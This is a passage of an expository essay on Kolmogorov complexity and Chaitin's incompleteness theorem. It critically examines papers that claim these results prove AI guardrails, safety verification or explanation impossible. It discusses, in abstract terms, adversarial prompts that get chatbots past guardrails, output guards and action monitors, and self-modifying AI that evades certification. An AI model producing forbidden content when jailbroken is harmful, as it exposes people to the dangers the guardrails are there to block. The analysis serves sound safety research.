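# Kolmogorov complexity, Chaitin's incompleteness theorem and arguments about the limits of AI

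## Kolmogorov complexity, its uncomputability and Chaitin's theorem

Kolmogorov complexity measures the information in a single object, such as a text, a picture or a number, encoded as a string of zeros and ones. The complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x. The concept dates from the 1960s and is the foundation of algorithmic information theory, a field between computer science, probability theory and logic. Its two best-known theorems are negative results. The first is that no program can calculate K(x) for every x. The second, named Chaitin's incompleteness theorem after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is that any formal theory of mathematics that proves only true statements has a limit L such that it cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any particular string x, even though this is true of all but finitely many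 strings. Chaitin's theorem has recently come up in arguments about AI guardrails.

### The definition and the choice of machine

*Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) gives the example of a six-million-bit string that repeats the pattern 000101 a million times. A program for it needs only the pattern, the number one million and an instruction to repeat, so the string's complexity is tiny compared with its length. If a string of the same length instead records six million coin tosses, almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than one that contains the whole string and prints it.

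Program length depends on the programming language, so the definition of K uses a fixed universal machine, a computer that can run any program. Under Chaitin's definition, a computer U is universal if, for every other computer C, it can produce any output of C from a program that is longer than C's by at most a fixed number of bits. This number depends on C but not on the output, and in practice the extra bits hold a description of C. Since any two universal machines can simulate each other, their values of K differ by less than a constant that is the same for all strings, a result called the invariance theorem. The choice of machine is therefore unimportant for very long strings, but it can matter for shorter ones. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that the constant can be arbitrarily large. If the values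 of K on two machines can differ by a thousand bits, we cannot use K to determine which of two forty-bit strings is simpler.

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff had the idea first, around 1960, while looking for a general method of prediction. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov published it in 1965 as a definition of the information in an individual object, along with the invariance theorem. Chaitin published his own version in 1966, while still a student.

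### Most strings are incompressible

K(x) is at most the length of x plus a constant, because a program can always contain x and print it.

Programs are strings of bits, so there is one program of zero bits, two of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. This gives 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻⁹ − 1 programs of at most n − 10 bits, and each outputs at most one string. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so fewer than one in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. Fewer than one in 500,000 has a program at least twenty bits shorter. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the general form as a theorem, which states that the share of n-bit strings with K(x) of at least n − c is greater than 1 − 2⁻ᶜ.

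A string is incompressible if no program much shorter than the string can produce it. A counting argument shows that nearly all strings are incompressible, but it does not identify any particular one, and the theorems below explain why doing so is so hard.

### Why no program computes K

The obvious way to find K(x), running all programs in order of length until one outputs x, fails because some programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which ones. A short program that has run for a year without printing anything may still print x later. The following proof shows that every other method fails too.

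1. Suppose that some program takes any string x and returns K(x).
2. Use it as a component of a second program, which also contains a number n. The second program goes through all strings in order (0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and so on), calculates K for each, and prints the first x with K(x) > n. The search must succeed, because the finitely many programs of n bits or fewer cannot output infinitely many strings.
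3. Now measure the second program. The component and the search loop take a fixed number of bits, say c. The number n takes about log₂ n bits in binary, or about 2 log₂ n in a coding that also marks where the number ends. The total is roughly c + 2 log₂ n.
4. When n is large enough, c + 2 log₂ n is smaller than n. The second program then prints a string x with K(x) > n, yet the program itself has fewer than n bits, so K(x) < n. This is a contradiction, and the program of step 1 cannot exist.

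The argument works because writing down a large number takes few bits. Raising n from a thousand to a million adds only about twenty bits to the program, but it adds 999,000 bits to the complexity of the string that the program is supposed to find.

The argument descends from the Berry paradox, which Bertrand Russell published and credited to the librarian G. G. Berry. The phrase "the smallest number that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words" has twelve words, yet it seems to define that very number. In English, one can blame the contradiction on the vagueness of "define". "Output of a program on machine U" is precise, so in the mathematical version the contradiction shows instead that no program can recognise the strings of high complexity. In his 1993 lecture *The Berry Paradox*, Chaitin described telephoning Kurt Gödel in early 1974 to tell him about an incompleteness proof based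 on Berry's paradox rather than the liar paradox. Gödel answered, "It doesn't matter which paradox you use."

Although K(x) is uncomputable, it can be approximated from above. The procedure runs the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps, then the first three for three, and so on, so that a program that never halts doesn't block the rest. Whenever a program halts with output x, its length is recorded if it is the shortest so far. This estimate never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but nothing in the procedure shows when it has done so. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that anyone can establish an upper bound on K(x) by exhibiting a program that outputs x, but there is no general way to certify that the program is the shortest.

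A compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that outputs the original file, so their combined length is an upper bound on the file's Kolmogorov complexity. But a compressor's failure to shrink a file doesn't show that the file's complexity is high. For instance, standard compressors can't shrink the first million binary digits of π, even though a short program can calculate them.

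### Chaitin's theorem and its proof

No algorithm can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. Chaitin's theorem shows that proof is limited too, even when the aim is only to show that no short program produces a particular string.

A formal theory here is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can list. Two examples are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A theory is sound if it proves only true statements. Chaitin's theorem, from 1974, is that for every sound formal theory there is a number L such that the theory proves no statement of the form K(x) > n, for any particular x, when n is greater than L. The smallest such L is the theory's Chaitin bound.

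The proof uses the same search as the uncomputability proof, but checks a list of proofs instead of running a hypothetical program for K. The search program contains the theory's axioms and rules and a number n. It lists the theory's proofs one by one until it finds one whose last line has the form "K(x) > n" for some specific string x, then prints x and halts. Suppose it does halt. Since the theory is sound, K(x) is greater than n. But the program has printed x, so K(x) is at most the program's length, which is a constant plus about 2 log₂ n. For large n, that length is less than n, which is a contradiction. Unlike the hypothetical program for K, the search program exists, so the assumption that it halts must be false. Therefore, for large n, the theory contains no proof that K(x) > n for any specific string x.

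Suppose that the search program for some theory takes 10,000 + 2 log₂ n bits. At n = 10,027 this is about 10,026.6 bits, just below n, and the gap widens as n grows. The theory therefore proves no statement K(x) > n from about n = 10,027 on. Among strings of a million bits, fewer than 1 in 2 to the power 989,972 have complexity of 10,027 or less. If the theory includes basic arithmetic, it can prove by the counting argument that all but a tiny fraction of the million-bit strings have complexity above 999,980. A million coin tosses will therefore almost certainly produce such a string, but the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above even 10,027.

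Chaitin's own proof does not fix n in advance. His search program looks for a theorem "K(x) > n" in which n is at least the length of the program's own input plus an adjustable number, which he sets to the number of bits needed to simulate the search on the universal machine. It follows that a theory whose axioms take p bits proves K(x) > n only if n < p + c, where c depends on the universal machine and is the same for all theories. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) notes that an earlier version, from 1971, counted the states of Turing machines instead of bits.

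The assumption of soundness can be weakened to consistency. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the theorem for any consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, a very weak fragment of Peano arithmetic. Consistency suffices because such a theory can prove every true upper bound on K(x). If "K(x) > n" is false, some program of at most n bits prints x, and the theory can verify this by working through the program's finite run. A theory that also proved "K(x) > n" would therefore be inconsistent. The paper also shows how to calculate from the theory a number above which the theorem holds, though it need not be the smallest such number.

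One can add "K(x) > 999,980" as a new axiom, where x is the million-bit string of coin tosses, with a negligible risk of error. But the axiom contains x, so it adds about a million bits to the theory. Chaitin summarized this by saying that proving a particular n-bit string random requires about n bits of axioms. He also proved that n bits plus a constant are enough if they are chosen well. One such axiom is "exactly h of the programs with at most n bits ever halt", where h is the correct number. One can then run all those programs until h of them have halted, and the others never will. The shortest halting program that outputs a given string gives that string's exact complexity, and every string that none of them outputs has complexity above n. The proofs, however, are immensely long.

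The axiom about h indicates how much mathematics is encoded in the values of K. *Are random axioms useful?* (2011) shows that adding the true complexity of every string to a theory of arithmetic as axioms is equivalent to adding all true universal statements, which say that every whole number has some mechanically checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, is a statement of this form. A complete table of K would decide all such questions, so it would be surprising if any modest set of axioms could generate the table.

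### What the bound measures

Chaitin drew a broader conclusion from his theorem, writing in 1974 that a set of theorems containing t bits of information cannot be deduced from axioms containing fewer. In a 1982 paper, *Goedel's Theorem and Information*, he wrote that he would like to say that "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield "a twenty-pound theorem". On this view, incompleteness is to be expected, because any theory contains a finite amount of information and mathematics as a whole contains an infinite amount. The remedy is to adopt new axioms for their fruitful consequences, much as physicists adopt new laws. Chaitin later said that a single fixed system would have made mathematics "a frozen cemetery" (quoted in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025).

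Chaitin's principle that a theorem cannot weigh more pounds than the axioms that prove it is false if taken literally. Peano arithmetic proves n + 1 = 1 + n for every number n, and these infinitely many theorems include strings of symbols as complex as one likes. Chaitin acknowledged this in 1992. In *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, Salehi (2023) describes how Chaitin amended the principle to say that axioms of complexity N cannot yield a theorem asserting that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. The amended principle is true, but Salehi observes that it restates the 1974 theorem. The logician Panu Raatikainen attributed the original error to a confusion of use and mention. The weight of the axioms is their complexity as text, whereas the weight of the theorem is a number that the theorem attributes to something else.

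A narrower claim is that a theory's Chaitin bound at least measures its power or information content. The logician Michiel van Lambalgen made the first sustained criticism of this claim. In *Algorithmic information theory* (1989), he argued that infinitely many theories of increasing strength, all between Peano arithmetic and set theory, share the same bound. Adding axioms never lowers the bound, so the bounds of all these theories lie between those of Peano arithmetic and set theory. There are only finitely many whole numbers in that interval, so infinitely many of the theories must share the same bound. Van Lambalgen added that nobody even knew how to show that set theory has a higher bound than Peano arithmetic.

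Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, went further and argued that the bound depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. His version of K(x) is the serial number of the first machine, in some numbering of all Turing machines, that prints x. Given a theory such as ZFC, one can build a machine that searches its theorems for one of the form "K(w) > 0" and prints w, then renumber the machines so that this one has number 0. (A standard theorem on self-reference guarantees that the construction is not circular.) If ZFC proved K(w) > 0 for any w, machine 0 would print w and K(w) would be 0. So ZFC proves no such theorem, and the bound is 0 for ZFC and every weaker theory down to Robinson arithmetic. Raatikainen could also make the bound as large as he liked by giving all the low numbers to machines that obviously do nothing. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity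 in perspective. Part I* (2010), one can also choose the reference machine so that the bound is zero when K is a length in bits.

Raatikainen granted that these codings are bizarre, but replied that there is no reason to single out any coding as the natural one. He also gave examples that do not need strange codings. Adding extremely complicated definitions to a theory can make its axioms arbitrarily complex, but the theory proves nothing new about its original subject matter, so the bound does not change. In another example, a finite list of true statements that certain machines never halt is added to Robinson arithmetic, a weak theory. With the right list, its bound exceeds that of second-order arithmetic, which is strong enough for practically all ordinary mathematics. The enlarged theory still proves hardly any mathematics.

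Raatikainen's positive account needs a small correction. He located the exact bound at the first machine that never halts but whose non-halting the theory cannot prove. Even when a theory cannot prove that a machine never halts, it may still be able to prove that the machine never prints a particular string. For example, if a machine searches for a contradiction in the theory and would print 0 on finding one, the theory can prove that the machine never prints 1. The machine that determines the bound may therefore come later in the numbering than he supposed. His conclusion largely stands, since that machine's position still depends on how the machines are ordered.

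Chaitin's inequality still holds, but it does not justify using the bound to measure theories against one another. For a fixed universal machine, the bound of every sound theory is less than the length of its axioms plus c. Raatikainen's recodings do not violate this, because they change c. A theory with a short description must have a low bound, but a theory with a long description may have a low bound too. Raatikainen thought the standard interpretation confused the number that Chaitin's proof supplies, which is sufficient, with the smallest number that would do, and this seems right. Chaitin found a limit on what theories of a given size can prove about complexity, and his axiom about h shows that some theories nearly reach it.

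In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* (2005), Cristian Calude and Helmut Jürgensen tried to rescue the principle that a theorem cannot weigh more than its axioms. They redefined a sentence's weight as its complexity minus its length. The equations n + 1 = 1 + n stay light on this measure because they grow longer as they grow more complex. Calude and Jürgensen stated that every sound theory with enough arithmetic has a limit N and cannot prove any sentence that weighs more than N. From this limit they derived that the chance of a true sentence of length n being provable tends to zero as n grows. They still conceded van Lambalgen's point, and wrote that on their approach it makes no sense to measure a theory's power by its complexity. In *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems* (2009), Bruno Grenet looked for other measures with the same property.

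Salehi objects to the revised measure as follows. Let S be any sentence that is heavier than N by a comfortable margin, and consider the sentence "if a contradiction holds, then S". It is a couple of symbols longer than S and at most slightly less complex, so it too is heavier than N. But it is a tautology, so every theory proves it, and the theorem of Calude and Jürgensen is false. This argument assumes that sufficiently heavy sentences exist. A defender could deny that, but if none exist, the theorem rules nothing out. Their proof suggests that none do, since it derives the limit N from the rules of grammar, which unprovable sentences also obey.

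Salehi then shows that some measures do satisfy the principle. For example, one can list all sentences and give each theory a weight equal to the binary fraction whose nth digit is 1 if the theory proves the nth sentence and 0 if it doesn't. A theory then never proves anything heavier than itself. But computing this weight requires knowing everything the theory proves, and Salehi proves that for ordinary first-order logic, no program can compute a measure that satisfies the principle and gives different weights to theories that are not equivalent.

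The most recent attempt to vindicate Chaitin's interpretation builds on *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (2013), in which Laurent Bienvenu and colleagues studied what a theory gains from axioms declaring particular strings incompressible. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021), Porter found this approach more promising than earlier ones but concluded that it also fails. Porter's own interpretation is more modest and fits the proof better than Chaitin's comparison of axioms and theorems by weight in pounds. On this interpretation, the theorem shows that anyone who adopts a sufficiently strong definition of randomness loses the ability to certify that a given string is random.

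## Whether Chaitin's theorem limits the verification and guarding of AI

Chaitin's theorem rules out proofs of one kind of statement, that a particular string has high complexity. Several researchers have concluded from it, or from related theorems, that nobody can guarantee the safety of an AI system. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty impossibility claims that bear on AI and sorts them by five mechanisms. Limits of deduction restrict what anyone can prove or decide. Limits of induction arise because many theories fit the same finite data. Limits of indistinguishability arise because even unlimited data may not reveal a system's inner structure. Trade-offs arise when no choice satisfies every goal at once, and intractability when a solution exists but takes too much time or memory to find.

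The survey lists Chaitin's theorem as a proven deductive limit, alongside Gödel's and Turing's results, and marks some other entries, such as unexplainability, as unproven. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that proofs of 100% safety are unattainable, because deductive systems have limits and because AI acts in a physical world whose axioms nobody knows, but that probabilistic guarantees remain possible. The second reason is a good one, since a proof about a machine is always a proof about some model of the machine. The first is incomplete, because a theory's inability to prove certain statements matters for safety only if safety depends on those statements. Two recent papers try to show that safety depends on the statements that Chaitin's theorem shows to be unprovable.

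### Vassilev's proof about forbidden prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, asks whether any set of guardrails can reliably block the prompts that a chatbot's policy forbids. He models guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His main theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts for which the checker accepts no proof. He concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system give out forbidden information.

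Vassilev's first example of a truth about forbidden prompts is that a certain prompt x is unacceptable under the policy. The proof instead uses the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", or K(x) > n.

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because putting a harmless sentence in front of a forbidden prompt gives a longer forbidden prompt.
2. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, so some forbidden prompt x has K(x) > n.
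3. A search program goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof that some forbidden x has K(x) > n. It then outputs x.
4. For large n the search program is shorter than n bits, so outputting x would lead to the same contradiction as in Chaitin's proof. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof, even though the statement is true of some forbidden prompts.

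This is Chaitin's argument applied to forbidden prompts, and it is correct. But it shows only that the checker cannot certify that x is complex. It gives no reason to think that it is hard to tell whether x is forbidden. Suppose a company forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". The theorem applies, because infinitely many prompts contain the word and no checker can prove how complex the most complex of them are. Yet a filter that looks for the word blocks all of them. A filter that refuses all prompts also misses no forbidden prompt, whatever the policy.

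The search in step 3 makes the gap a bigger problem, because it goes through the forbidden prompts one by one and so needs a program that can recognise them. Such a program would itself be a perfect filter. Searching through all strings avoids this, but then the argument no longer depends on x being forbidden. To reach his conclusion, Vassilev would also have to assume either that a guardrail must prove a prompt complex before blocking it, which no real guardrail does, or that no program can recognise the forbidden prompts.

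Vassilev also argues that a finite set of rules cannot handle the endless ambiguity of human language. This is a more plausible reason to expect jailbreaks, but it does not depend on Chaitin's theorem. It is also not a proof, since one finite rule can cover infinitely many prompts, as the rule about "bomb" does. That rule is poor because it blocks history essays and lets paraphrases through. It is hard to write a rule that matches what the company wants to prevent, but this has little to do with the complexity of individual prompts.

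A second version of the theorem is meant for real systems, whose context window limits the length of a prompt. The argument fails here because the set of forbidden prompts is finite. By Vassilev's figure of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about four million characters, or 32 million bits, so no prompt that fits in it has a complexity much above 32 million. The contradiction in step 4 arises only if n is larger than the length of the search program, which contains the checker. If the checker is a neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, the weights take up 16 billion bits, five hundred times the size of the window. Unless they can be compressed enormously, K(x) > n is false for every prompt in the window at such an n. Vassilev notes that the statement may be false for every forbidden prompt and counts the theorem as satisfied in that case, because the checker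 accepts no proof. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot certify.

The finite argument works for a small checker, such as one based on ZFC, but not for every checker. Chaitin's axiom about h, the number of programs with at most n bits that ever halt, takes only about four megabytes when n is slightly above 32 million. A checker with the correct axiom could prove the exact complexity of every prompt in the window. Nobody could find the right value of h in practice, and the proofs would be absurdly long, but the theorem limits neither the search for h nor the length of the proofs. Vassilev's observation that there are far too many possible prompts to test them all is a stronger argument.

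Two further theorems, which don't mention policies, state that for every AI system there are truths it cannot verify. For unlimited inputs this is just Chaitin's theorem, and Vassilev adds that this limit doesn't prevent AI from proving things unknown to humanity.

Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the work in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026. In June, NIST publicised the proof as showing that some prompt can always get an AI system past its guardrails. It advised continually searching for new adversarial prompts and updating guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly from successful attacks. People jailbreak AI systems so often that this advice is sensible regardless of Chaitin's theorem.

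### Hasan's proof about compliant behaviour

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, credits Vassilev as a key inspiration but considers permitted behaviour instead of forbidden prompts. He encodes an AI system's input and output and the policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output satisfies the policy on that input. The verifier is a sound formal theory, which certifies x by proving P(x).

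Hasan assumes that for infinitely many lengths m, at least a fixed fraction of all m-bit strings comply with the policy P. A counting argument then shows that some compliant strings have very high complexity. His theorem is that for all large enough n, the verifier proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". This holds whatever the policy P is, because a theory that proves "P(x) and K(x) > n" also proves K(x) > n, which Chaitin's theorem rules out for large n.

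The corollary leaves out the second half of the statement "P(x) and K(x) > n". According to the corollary, no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds any fixed bound. The abstract makes the stronger claim that no compliant instance can be certified once its complexity exceeds a threshold. But a theory that cannot prove "P(x) and K(x) > n" may still be able to prove P(x). For example, if a policy requires outputs to end in 0, half of all outputs comply, including some of enormous complexity, and a very weak theory can certify each of them by checking the last bit. The theory cannot prove that the complex outputs are complex, but certifying compliance doesn't require such a proof.

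Chaitin's theorem limits verification when compliance requires high complexity, but few safety policies require this. Suppose a policy requires a million-bit encryption key to have complexity above 999,980, so that no short program can reproduce it. Coin tossing will almost certainly produce a compliant key, yet a theory whose Chaitin bound is about 10,000 cannot prove that any specific key complies.

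An argument that does not use complexity can also rescue the corollary. Because x includes the policy, P covers every policy expressible in the chosen formal language. If the language can express "the program in the input never halts", no sound theory can prove every true P(x), by Turing's and Gödel's results. Adding irrelevant random bits to the input makes the unprovable cases arbitrarily complex. But the unprovability then comes from the property that the policy tests, and it already occurs in simple cases.

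Hasan proposes that each output come with a proof of compliance, so that the receiver only has to check it. His corollary still applies, because he defines the fixed verifier as certifying x if there is any proof of P(x) that it accepts. If it cannot certify x, there is no acceptable proof to attach. The AI system could supply new axioms with its proof, but then somebody would have to judge whether those axioms are true.

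Attached proofs are still useful because finding a proof can be much harder than checking one, and the system that produced the output has to find it. This remedy works wherever compliant outputs have proofs, so it depends on the corollary being false for the policies that people care about.

### Verifying every system and verifying one

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) make a broader claim in *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. They argue that full alignment between AI and humans is mathematically impossible, and that the best protection is therefore an ecosystem of competing AI systems with different goals. They cite Chaitin along with Turing and Gödel, but their proof uses only the halting problem.

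For any Turing machine M, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues construct an AI agent that simulates M. The agent's outputs settle to a constant if M halts and keep changing if it never does. A method for deciding, for every agent, whether its outputs settle would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. They then extend the result from the constructed agent to "any LLM AI agent" and infer that steering an AI is also impossible.

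The construction shows that no single method gives the right answer for all agents, not that any particular agent is impossible to verify. If M halts after three steps, anyone can check this and prove that the agent built from it settles. An agent that always answers "no" also settles. The halting problem concerns a method that must work for every program, but developers choose what they build and can restrict themselves to designs they know how to verify.

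The argument has two further gaps. An agent can settle on harmful answers, so settling does not establish alignment. An agent may also be safe even if nobody can prove it. Undecidability would mean at most that no general test for alignment exists. The experiments in the same paper also count against the claim that steering is impossible, since Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues found that guardrails effectively constrained the behaviour of proprietary models in debates.

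Individual pieces of ordinary software can be verified even though no method can verify every program. By Rice's theorem, which generalises Turing's result, no program can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as crashing on some input. But Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small test programs that feed data to the libraries, and establish that each exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on inputs under 64 megabytes.

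These proofs are also relevant to Hasan's claim about complexity. A 64-megabyte input has about half a billion bits. Nearly all inputs of that size are incompressible, so their complexity is far above the Chaitin bound of any proof system whose rules fit in a few megabytes. The proofs still cover all of them, because proving a statement about all inputs doesn't require proving the complexity of any particular input.

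The comparison with AI is limited because the libraries are conventional software, and "does not crash" is much easier to define than "does not help anyone cause harm". The proofs also assume a model of a RISC-V processor and a Linux environment, so they don't cover a faulty chip. Every proof about a machine has this kind of limit, which is the survey's point about the physical world.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that an algorithm can in principle verify one fixed finite system, though in the worst case the calculation is impractically long. He argues that this is not enough for an AI that can rewrite itself, because no algorithm can tell for every such system whether its next version will still be safe. He thus disputes a 2025 argument by Melo and colleagues that restricting AI to systems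 that are certain to halt avoids the undecidability of alignment.

Self-modification is a serious problem for verification, since a certificate for today's system provides little assurance about tomorrow's. But Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is also about a single method that works for all systems. A developer can refuse to install a new version until someone has verified it, though this means rejecting some versions that are safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards safeguards such as attached proofs as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. That description seems fair, but it doesn't establish how large the sacrifices are in practice.

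### Policies that no program can decide

Some policies make perfect guarding impossible. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a guard that inspects a language model's outputs, and they assume that the model can produce every finite string. They call a guard perfect if it stops all forbidden outputs and lets all others through. A policy is decidable if some program can tell for every string whether the policy forbids it. Amer and colleagues show that decidable policies have a perfect guard and that undecidable ones do not.

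A program that decides the policy can serve as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that a perfect guard exists. To decide whether the policy forbids a string w, one can run the model on all prompts and random choices until it outputs w, which must happen eventually, and then check whether the guard blocks it. If the policy is undecidable, every guard must make infinitely many mistakes, because a list of corrections would turn a guard with only finitely many into a program that decides the policy.

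The policy about "bomb" and the policy that an output must end in 0 are both decidable. Amer and colleagues prove that some idealised policies are undecidable, such as those that judge an output by whether it is a true statement of arithmetic or by what it does when run as a program. For these, a guard that lets nothing forbidden through must also block infinitely many permitted outputs. This theorem supplies the premise that Vassilev's argument lacks, but it is weaker than his conclusion, because a guard can still stop everything forbidden if it also refuses some permitted outputs.

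The theorem gives no lower bound on how often a guard errs in ordinary use. If outputs have a maximum length, a perfect guard exists for every policy, because a finite table could list all forbidden outputs. Such a table would be too large to use, and Amer and colleagues cite work by Ball and colleagues showing that, under cryptographic assumptions, an efficient filter may not exist even where a perfect one does. For real systems, this limit on efficiency looks more relevant than any theorem about strings of unlimited length. Amer and colleagues also point out that controlling actions can be easier than controlling text. Whether a program will ever delete a file is undecidable in general, but a monitor that sees each action before it happens can stop the deletion.

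Panigrahy and Sharan prove a different kind of limit in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, presented in 2026 at FORC, a conference on responsible computing. They consider an AI system that judges whether programs halt on every input and may answer "don't know". The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every case that a human can provably solve. They prove that no such system can have all three properties.

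The proof constructs a program G from A. G receives a program P and a record of a run of A. If the record is of a genuine run in which A concluded that P always halts, G runs P on the same two inputs and outputs something different from P's result. Otherwise G halts at once. If A is accurate, G always halts, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always halts. But if A ever concluded that G always halts, then G, given itself and the record of that run, would have to output something different from its own output, which is impossible. So A can never conclude that G always halts, although anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove it in a few lines.

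Panigrahy and Sharan extend this to the question of whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful, provided that A always halts and never enters a harmful state itself. Unlike in Vassilev's and Hasan's proofs, the statement that A cannot certify is the safety claim itself. A time limit doesn't remove the problem, because for any number of steps T, there is a program that provably doesn't halt within T steps but for which A must answer "don't know" unless A itself runs for almost T steps.

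The survey's more hopeful conclusion about probabilistic guarantees also needs qualifying. Panigrahy and Sharan allowed A's probability estimates to be off by up to 0.25, and still found a program that halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains. This is a worst case, and they stress that such a system could solve a vast number of other problems.

Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior to AI in general. People can certify G because they are separate from A and assume that it is accurate, and a second AI system that made the same assumption could certify G too. If someone could write out a person's reasoning as a program, the same construction would produce a case that this person could not certify without error. Training A to handle G doesn't remove the limit, because the construction then produces a new program that the improved system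 can't certify without error. But A abstains on these programs, so a company that runs only what A certifies would reject some harmless programs without running a harmful one.

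## Whether incompressibility makes advanced AI unexplainable

Knowing why an AI system makes its decisions would help even if nobody can prove that the system is safe. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He calls this unexplainability. A related claim, incomprehensibility, is that for certain decisions no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He exempts narrow systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

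### The argument from compression

Yampolskiy gives the example of a neural network that uses a hundred features of a loan applicant to approve or refuse the loan. A list of all the features and all the network's weights would be accurate but useless to the applicant. An explanation that mentions only the one or two most important features would be easy to follow but inaccurate, because the other features also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

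1. A decision depends entirely on the input data and the model.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision.
3. Explaining is therefore a form of lossless compression, which shortens a file in such a way that one can recover it exactly.
4. An integer can encode any combination of data and model, and by the counting argument some integers cannot be compressed.
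5. Some decisions therefore have no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible.

An AI system could avoid the problem by making only decisions that it can explain. Yampolskiy objects that these would not always be the best decisions, so this restriction could itself be unsafe.

The argument relies only on counting, so it would be just as strong if a program could compute K. If anything, Chaitin's theorem makes the argument harder to apply, because a theory with a low Chaitin bound cannot prove that any particular large network is incompressible.

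Step 4 shows that incompressible integers exist, but not that trained models are among them. Training does not pick weights at random. Some systems learn a game such as Go purely by playing against themselves. Suppose the training of such a system is deterministic, its code, the rules of the game and the random seed take up one megabyte, and the resulting network has 50 million 16-bit weights. The weights take up 100 megabytes, but the code, rules and seed together form a program that outputs them, so their complexity is at most about one megabyte. For a language model, the program must also include the training text, which can be larger than the weights, so this bound doesn't show whether those weights are compressible.

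The input may be incompressible even if the model is not, but that does not by itself make the model's decision unexplainable. Suppose a program refuses every loan application whose first bit is 0. Most million-bit applications are incompressible, and so is the combination of such an application with the program. By Yampolskiy's reasoning, the refusal would have no accurate and comprehensible explanation, yet "the first bit was 0" explains it completely.

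The mistake is in step 3. An explanation has to keep the information relevant to the decision, as stated in step 2, whereas lossless compression keeps everything. Predicting all of a model's decisions would require a full description of the model, but explaining one decision usually takes much less.

Suppose that the network in the loan example adds up points and refuses anyone with a negative total. An applicant's debts and missed payments subtract 50 points, and the other 98 features can add at most 40. "We refused because of your debts and missed payments" is then a short and fully accurate explanation, in the sense that no change to the other features would have altered the decision. In a closer case, dozens of features may matter, and a short explanation may have to leave some of them out. Yampolskiy is right about such cases, but the obstacle is how the features combine. It has little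 to do with the number of bits, since a hundred 16-bit weights take only 200 bytes.

### Decisions as conjectures

Yampolskiy's other argument treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. For example, a proof that a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in twelve moves would explain why a chess program made it. He maps an AI's decisions to conjectures about the natural numbers, and explanations to proofs of those conjectures. Gödel's theorem implies that some true conjectures are unprovable, and he concludes that some decisions are unexplainable. He claims only that the mapping is a useful tool for showing impossibility, not that it preserves the meaning of the decisions.

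This caveat undermines the argument. If the mapping need not preserve meaning, we can map a loan refusal to an unprovable conjecture or to 1 + 1 = 2, and neither choice affects whether the bank can explain the refusal. The argument needs a mapping under which the conjecture states what the explanation is supposed to establish.

One can always prove that a system produces a particular output from a particular input by writing out the calculation step by step. Gödel's theorem can apply when the explanation must also establish that the decision was correct, for instance when the system has to judge whether a program halts. But a system that judges correctly without a proof must have relied on other evidence or on luck, and one would have to state which to explain the decision honestly.

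In their later survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy list unexplainability as unproven, noting that the argument equates explanation with proof, assumes honesty or access to the full model, and doesn't specify what an explanation's accuracy is measured against. They also list incomprehensibility as unproven, because the argument for it defines understanding only vaguely, as checking a proof. They list as proven a narrower theorem by Charlesworth, who defines comprehension as the ability to produce correct proofs about a system and shows that no agent can fully comprehend itself by that definition.

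### Short and comprehensible are different things

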